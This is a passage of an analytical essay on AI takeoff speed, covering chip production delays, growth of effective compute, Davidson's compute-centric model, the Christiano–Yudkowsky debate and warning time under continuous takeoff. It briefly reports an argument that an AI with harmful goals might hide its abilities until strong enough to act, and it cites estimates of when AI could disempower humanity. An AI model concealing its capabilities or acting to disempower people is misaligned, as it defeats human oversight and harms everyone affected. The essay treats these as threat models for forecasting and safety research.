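- Customers switch to it as fast as they switched to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, so its share of spending rises from 20 percent in the first quarter to 79 percent in the fifth, and then stays there.
- The industry's latest quarter of production supplied about a fifth of all the AI computing power installed on day one. This is consistent with 2.5-fold annual growth.
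- Nobody retires any chips.

If growth continues at 2.5-fold a year, a stock of 100 units becomes 314 before the first new chip starts work. In the next quarter, the industry would normally add 81 units. Since a fifth of spending now buys chips with twice the performance per dollar, the new design supplies 32 units and older designs supply 65. The new chips then account for 8 percent of the stock of 411 units.

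The same calculation for slower growth in production gives the following dates:

| Annual growth in new computing power without the new design | New design reaches 10% of installed power | New design reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | 44 months |
| 1.9-fold | 19 months | 29 months |
| 2.5-fold | 18 months | 27 months |

Fast growth helps a new design spread because older chips quickly become a small part of the total. The middle row is the case where AI can no longer take production from other customers.

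In the fastest case, the world would have only a third more AI computing power after 27 months than without the new design, which would put it less than four months ahead of the growth trend. With a design ten times as good, the gain would pass 50 percent after about 20 months, and the world would be 1.7 years ahead of the trend after 30 months.

The delay supports the fifth premise for at least the first year after AI starts to produce much better designs. After that, whether the premise holds depends on how much better the designs are. A stream of large improvements could steepen the trend considerably because, although each would be delayed by about 15 months, many could be in production at once.

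### Using existing factories and chips

The timeline already allows for the common reply that a new design does not need a new factory. TSMC is also converting equipment from its 5-nanometre process to the more advanced 3-nanometre one, and moves work between these processes and its 7-nanometre lines to increase output. Chip makers can also buy upgrades that help installed ASML machines process more wafers. Tom's Hardware notes that these upgrades add capacity much faster than new machines or factories. Strong demand for them helped put ASML's revenue from servicing and upgrades €400 million above its forecast in the third quarter of 2026.

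Better *firmware*, the basic software that controls a chip, could avoid the production delay. So could better compilers, which translate a program into instructions for the chip. Such an improvement can reach installed hardware within days. If it doubled the useful performance of every chip, it would immediately achieve far more than the design that is twice as good does in 27 months.

The GB300's disappointing result with Kimi K3 suggests that some performance is going unused, but Google reports only small savings from AlphaEvolve. Engineers have already worked hard on the most important software, and utilisation can't exceed 100 percent. Software improvements may double performance on some tasks, but these gains will run out much sooner than gains from better chip designs.

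### Faster construction

Robots and better planning might shorten factory construction, though there is little direct evidence so far. ASML's annual report describes using AI to help its engineers diagnose faulty machines and to bring new products to market sooner, but gives no figures for the time saved. xAI built Colossus quickly, which is better evidence that large construction projects can go much faster, but it did so without advanced robots, and a data centre is far simpler than a chip factory.

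Construction is also only part of the wait. If a factory needs two and a half years to build and another year and a half to reach full output, using AI to halve the construction time would cut the total from four years to two and three quarters. To shorten the rest, AI would have to help engineers find the causes of defects and adjust hundreds of manufacturing steps. It might do this well, but each adjustment needs a test on real wafers, which take months to pass through the factory.

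### Crisis spending

A government or company that feared losing a race might try to speed up chip production by spending more, and money has helped a little. Strong demand led TSMC to bring forward its second Arizona factory, and ASML is raising its output of standard EUV machines by almost half in 2026. But TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that Wei warned TSMC's record capital spending in 2026 would add little to output that year and only slightly more in 2027.

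In the short run, extra spending mostly raises prices. TSMC's gross margin rose from 59.9 percent in 2025 to 66.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026. ASML and its main customers have agreed on higher prices for new machines, and the increases will take full effect from 2028. A buyer that spends more to get hardware sooner can therefore worsen price-performance for all buyers.

The fastest way to make more AI chips would be to take production from other customers. A government could order factories to make AI chips instead of phone processors. For a chip already in production, making the wafers, packaging the chips and installing them would take about seven months. At TSMC this could raise the output of AI wafers by at most a factor of 2.4 to 4.7, as calculated above. The supply of packaging and memory would have to grow just as much, and in late 2026 there was already too little of either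 for the wafers AI companies had.

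## Why a smooth hardware trend can accompany a fast takeoff

Even if the argument from hardware succeeds and AI capability never jumps far above its past trend, takeoff could still be short, because a smooth trend can be steep. The size of a discontinuity is how far a single advance exceeds the earlier trend, while the length of takeoff depends on the trend's slope and how much further AI capability has to rise.

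People often say "slow" takeoff when they mean a smooth one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff speeds by calendar time. In AI Impacts' summary, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects to calling a smooth takeoff slow. It tentatively argues that smooth takeoffs would be faster on average, because weak AI systems would already be helping researchers build stronger ones, and researchers would have much less of that help before a sudden breakthrough.

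### Crossing a 10,000-fold gap

In a 2023 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated how far AI has to go during takeoff, measured in the effective compute needed for training. His best guess was that AI that can do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much as AI that can do 20 percent of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. He considered anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible.

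The time needed to cross this gap at a constant growth rate is

years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(growth factor per year)

If price-performance rose 1.4-fold a year and nothing else changed, crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take about 27 years. But developers also spend more each year and find better algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading models has recently grown between 4.2-fold and fivefold a year. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency triples annually, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year and crosses the gap in about three and a half years.

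| What grows | Growth in effective compute per year | Tenfold gap | 10,000-fold gap | 100-million-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance only | 1.4-fold | 6.8 years | 27 years | 55 years |
| Price-performance and algorithms | 4.2-fold | 1.6 years | 6.4 years | 13 years |
| Training compute and algorithms | 13.5-fold | 0.9 years | 3.5 years | 7.1 years |

Each row would be a straight line on a logarithmic chart, with no discontinuity. Cheaper hardware accounts for only about an eighth of the growth in the last row, so the price-performance trend alone is little help in predicting how long takeoff will last.

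A trend this steep also makes large jumps count as small under AI Impacts' measure, which expresses them in years of progress at the previous rate. At 13.5-fold growth a year, the 10,000-fold gap equals three and a half years of progress. Even if a developer crossed it overnight, the discontinuity in effective compute would be far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate jump. An argument that rules out only ten-year jumps in effective compute therefore does not rule out an overnight takeoff.

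### Davidson's compute-centric model

The calculation above assumes constant growth, but AI would probably speed up its own development during takeoff. The Open Philanthropy report simulates this feedback in small steps of time:

1. Multiply the quality of AI software, the FLOP that a dollar buys and the dollars spent on the largest training run. The result is the effective compute of that run.
2. Convert effective compute into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do.
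3. Calculate how much AI's work on those tasks adds to software research, hardware research and the wider economy.
4. Use the extra research to improve software and price-performance, and the larger economy to increase training budgets.
5. Repeat with the new values.

For the second step, Davidson assumed that, with 2020 algorithms, 10³⁶ FLOP would be enough to train AI that can do every cognitive task, and 10³² FLOP would be enough for 20 percent of them. A task counts only if companies could profitably hand it to AI within a year of making that a priority and there is enough computing power to replace the people who do it now. The model therefore forecasts what AI could automate, whether or not companies use it.

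For the third step, suppose AI automates a share x of the tasks in a field. People can then concentrate on the rest, which raises output by a factor of at least 1 ÷ (1 − x). Davidson's best guess is that unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks could raise output by a factor of as much as 1 ÷ (1 − x)³. Automating 20 percent of the tasks multiplies output by 1.25 to 2, and automating half multiplies it by 2 to 8. In the full model, shortages of equipment or of computing power for experiments reduce these gains.

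| Version of the estimate | Time from 20 percent of tasks to all of them |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation without help from AI | 8 years |
| Detailed model without help from AI | 12 years |
| Detailed model with help from AI | 5 years |
| Median of simulations with varied inputs | 3 years |

The last estimate is lower than the one before it for two reasons. In simulations where human-level AI is fairly easy to train, the gap cannot be very large, so the median gap is only about 2,000-fold. Some simulations also assume that AI research is easier to automate than other work, so AI has already taken over much of the research by the time it can do 20 percent of all tasks. The middle 80 percent of simulations range from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

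The size of the gap matters a great deal, but the evidence for its size is weak. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that AI might need two more improvements of that size to cross the gap, or almost 100,000 times as much compute. He got only about 100 times when he extrapolated from brain size and IQ in humans. Machines are much better at some tasks than others, so they might do the first 20 percent long before the last. But many jobs are hard to automate partially, and an AI that could take over a fifth of the work without a long reorganisation might be nearly able to take over all of it.

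Takeoff speed also depends on the strength of research bottlenecks and on how much compute human-level AI needs in total. If it needs relatively little, a developer will still be using a small share of the world's chips when takeoff starts, and can speed up by using more of them. In Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, lowering the median requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP raises his probability of a takeoff shorter than a year from about 25 to about 40 percent.

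Several of the model's inputs are now out of date. It assumed that AI software would initially double in quality every two and a half years, or improve by 32 percent a year, although Davidson called this conservative. Central estimates for language models are now about threefold a year or higher. Davidson also guessed that worldwide spending on computing would double about every three years once investors recognised AI's potential. Spending on the AI chips that Epoch AI tracks rose 16-fold in less than three years, partly because AI took a larger share of chip production.

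At the faster rates, Davidson's dates arrive much sooner. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020, Grok 4's training run in 2025 was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. At 13.5-fold growth a year, the largest run would pass Davidson's 20 percent mark in early 2028 and his 100 percent mark in the second half of 2031, compared with a median of 2043 in his report. These dates depend on his guess of 10³⁶ FLOP and assume that measured progress on language models carries over to everything else AI would have to learn.

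In Davidson's 2023 model, scarce compute can cap research effort, but his 2025 model with Houlden omits that cap. Whitfill and Wu's estimates conflict, so it is still unclear which version is right. Tadepalli's model has separate measures of efficiency and capability instead of a single scale.

The 2023 model also assumes that capability improves continuously with effective compute, so it provides no evidence that takeoff will be smooth. It does show that a smooth takeoff could be fast. Even with this assumption, Davidson put about a 15 percent chance on takeoff lasting less than a year and about 60 percent on less than five years.

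### Christiano's test and Yudkowsky's objections

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on economic growth instead of effective compute. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano expects growth to pass through a stage of roughly 19 percent a year before it becomes extreme, but he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

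His main argument is that before anyone builds an extraordinarily useful machine, someone can usually build a slightly worse one that is still very useful, and investors have strong reasons to fund it. When critics cite sudden advances such as AlphaGo, he replies that too few people had been working on the problem to fill in the intermediate steps. He expects far fewer such surprises once AI attracts trillions of dollars.

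One of Yudkowsky's objections is that regulations could keep moderately capable AI out of the economy. For example, self-driving cars might work well for years before governments allow them on the roads. Another is that an AI with harmful goals might hide its abilities until it was strong enough to act. In both cases, output would look normal while capability rose steadily, and then change abruptly.

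Yudkowsky also doubts that the smooth measures are the ones people care about. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, it earns a paper in a minor journal, and the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. Christiano answers that he would also predict gradual change in jobs, revenue or any other practical measure Yudkowsky names.

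World output is also a poor test of smoothness because, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out, AI could improve gradually and have little effect on total output until it was almost transformative. The table shows total output if the ordinary economy starts at 100 units and grows 3 percent a year, while AI's contribution starts at one unit and triples or quadruples every year.

| Year | Total output if AI's share triples | Total output if AI's share quadruples |
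|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 101 |
| 1 | 106 | 107 |
| 2 | 115 | 122 |
| 3 | 136 | 173 |
| 4 | 194 | 369 |
| 5 | 359 | 1,140 |
| 6 | 848 | 4,215 |

If AI's contribution triples each year, total output more than triples between years 1 and 5, before it first more than doubles in a single year, so takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. If the contribution quadruples each year, output more than doubles between years 3 and 4 after rising only 1.8-fold over the previous four years, so takeoff is fast by the same test. Yet AI's contribution grows at a constant rate in both cases.

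Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree most deeply about AI that improves itself. Christiano argues that AI will be mediocre at self-improvement before it becomes great at it, so progress will speed up gradually. Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, where a small change in how many new neutrons each neutron produces has enormous consequences. With 0.999 new neutrons for each old one, a population of 1,000 practically disappears after 10,000 generations, while with 1.001 it grows to about 22 million.

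The comparison is good evidence that a small change in feedback can eventually matter a lot, as it does in the condition for a software intelligence explosion. It is weaker evidence that the effect would be sudden. A neutron generation takes a tiny fraction of a second, but a generation of AI research takes weeks or months, and such a small difference would take many generations to become visible. Astral Codex Ten adds that AI has no equivalent of neutrons escaping or decaying, and that programming assistants already contribute a little to AI research. Yudkowsky's argument requires a large range of ability in which further improvement barely helps, followed by a point where it suddenly helps enormously.

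Events so far do little to settle the dispute. Investment in AI has reached the scale Christiano had in mind, and broad measures of capability have risen fairly steadily, as he would expect. But Yudkowsky also expects steady progress until shortly before a catastrophe. The two had trouble finding a near-term question they disagreed on, and eventually bet on whether AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by an agreed date. Yudkowsky thought this only slightly more likely than Christiano did, so the result could provide little evidence about who is right about takeoff.

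### When researchers run on the hardware they improve

In an older argument, a perfectly regular hardware trend leads to infinite computing speed. Chalmers calls this the "speed explosion" in *The Singularity* (2010) and traces it to Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Solomonoff expected self-improving AI to arrive between 1991 and 2045. Yudkowsky gave a short version of the argument in a 1996 essay, assuming that computing speed doubles every two "subjective" years, meaning years as the researchers experience them.

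While humans do the research, two subjective years are also two calendar years. Now suppose AI researchers with human-level ability take over and run on the computers they design. They start at human speed and double the speed of computers in two years. On the new computers they think twice as fast, so the next two subjective years take one calendar year, and the two after that take six months. The total is

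2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Within four years, the researchers would have doubled their speed infinitely many times. If each improvement took effect immediately instead of after a full doubling, this would take about 2.9 years. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics would stop the doubling at some point, but perhaps only at speeds far beyond those of human brains.

Physical production keeps faster thinking from proportionally speeding up the supply of better computers. Suppose only nine months of the original two years were research that speeds up when researchers think faster, and the other 15 months were spent manufacturing and installing a new design.

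| Doubling | Researchers' speed (human = 1) | Years elapsed if everything speeds up | Years elapsed with 15 months of production each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 3 | 3.6 |
| 3rd | 4 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 3.75 | 6.4 |
| 10th | 512 | 3.996 | 14 |

With the production delay, each doubling takes at least 15 months, no matter how fast the researchers think. Growth in the hardware trend therefore rises from 41 percent a year to about 74 percent, instead of becoming infinite. Researchers could weaken this limit by starting on the next design while factories were still making the last one, but they would then have to design several generations of chips without measurements from the earlier ones.

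Faster hardware also doesn't always make an individual AI think faster. A language model's writing speed usually depends on memory bandwidth, which doubled only every 4.1 years in Epoch AI's older data. If the first doubling took that long and each later one took half as long as the one before, the whole series would take a little over eight years, even without any production delay. Much of the recent progress in chips has instead allowed developers to run more copies at once. Solomonoff also considered this kind of growth, which Chalmers calls a "population explosion".

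Chalmers thought software was the main bottleneck and that hardware trends were a poor guide to when AI would arrive. He also notes that Yudkowsky wrote an essay predicting a singularity by 2021, but later marked it obsolete and stopped endorsing the argument from hardware trends.

Yudkowsky kept a more general argument, which he made in reply to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. A mind running a million times as fast as a human could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, so it would be strange if its next generation of hardware still took a year and a half. Manufacturing the hardware would take much longer than the thinking, but the old doubling time partly reflects how fast humans think, so it might not last.

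### What continuity still buys

A continuous takeoff can give people warning. They can study how systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones fail, and persuade governments to act before the situation becomes desperate. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. This seems right for safety research that requires experiments on advanced systems, but only if takeoff lasts long enough to finish them.

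Continuity also makes it harder for one developer to leap ahead, because its rivals have systems almost as good. How much this helps depends on the speed of takeoff. The table assumes that AI crosses a 10,000-fold gap at a constant rate. It shows how large an advantage a six-month lead would give during that period, and how many new models a developer could learn from if it released two a year.

| Length of takeoff | Leader's advantage in effective compute | New models during takeoff |
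|---|---|---|
| 27 years | 1.2-fold | About 55 |
| 3.5 years | 3.7-fold | 7 |
| 1 year | 100-fold | 2 |
| 3 months | The whole gap | At most 1 |

In a takeoff of three and a half years, a developer six months behind would still have a system broadly comparable to the leader's. In a one-year takeoff, the same lag would mean a gap about as large as that between successive early GPT models. In a three-month takeoff, the leader could finish before its nearest rival began, even though the leader's progress had been continuous.

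Warning signs become less useful in a similar way. If a government needed two years to pass and enforce a law, and AI took three and a half years to cross the gap, effective compute would grow 180-fold during those two years, which is more than half of takeoff on a logarithmic scale. The warning signs could also be weak. Davidson gives about a 15 percent chance that AI will be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when it first becomes able to disempower humanity. One reason is that companies might keep their best systems for AI research instead of selling access to them.

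In Davidson's model, progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research, so more of the time to react comes early in takeoff, when the systems seem least alarming.
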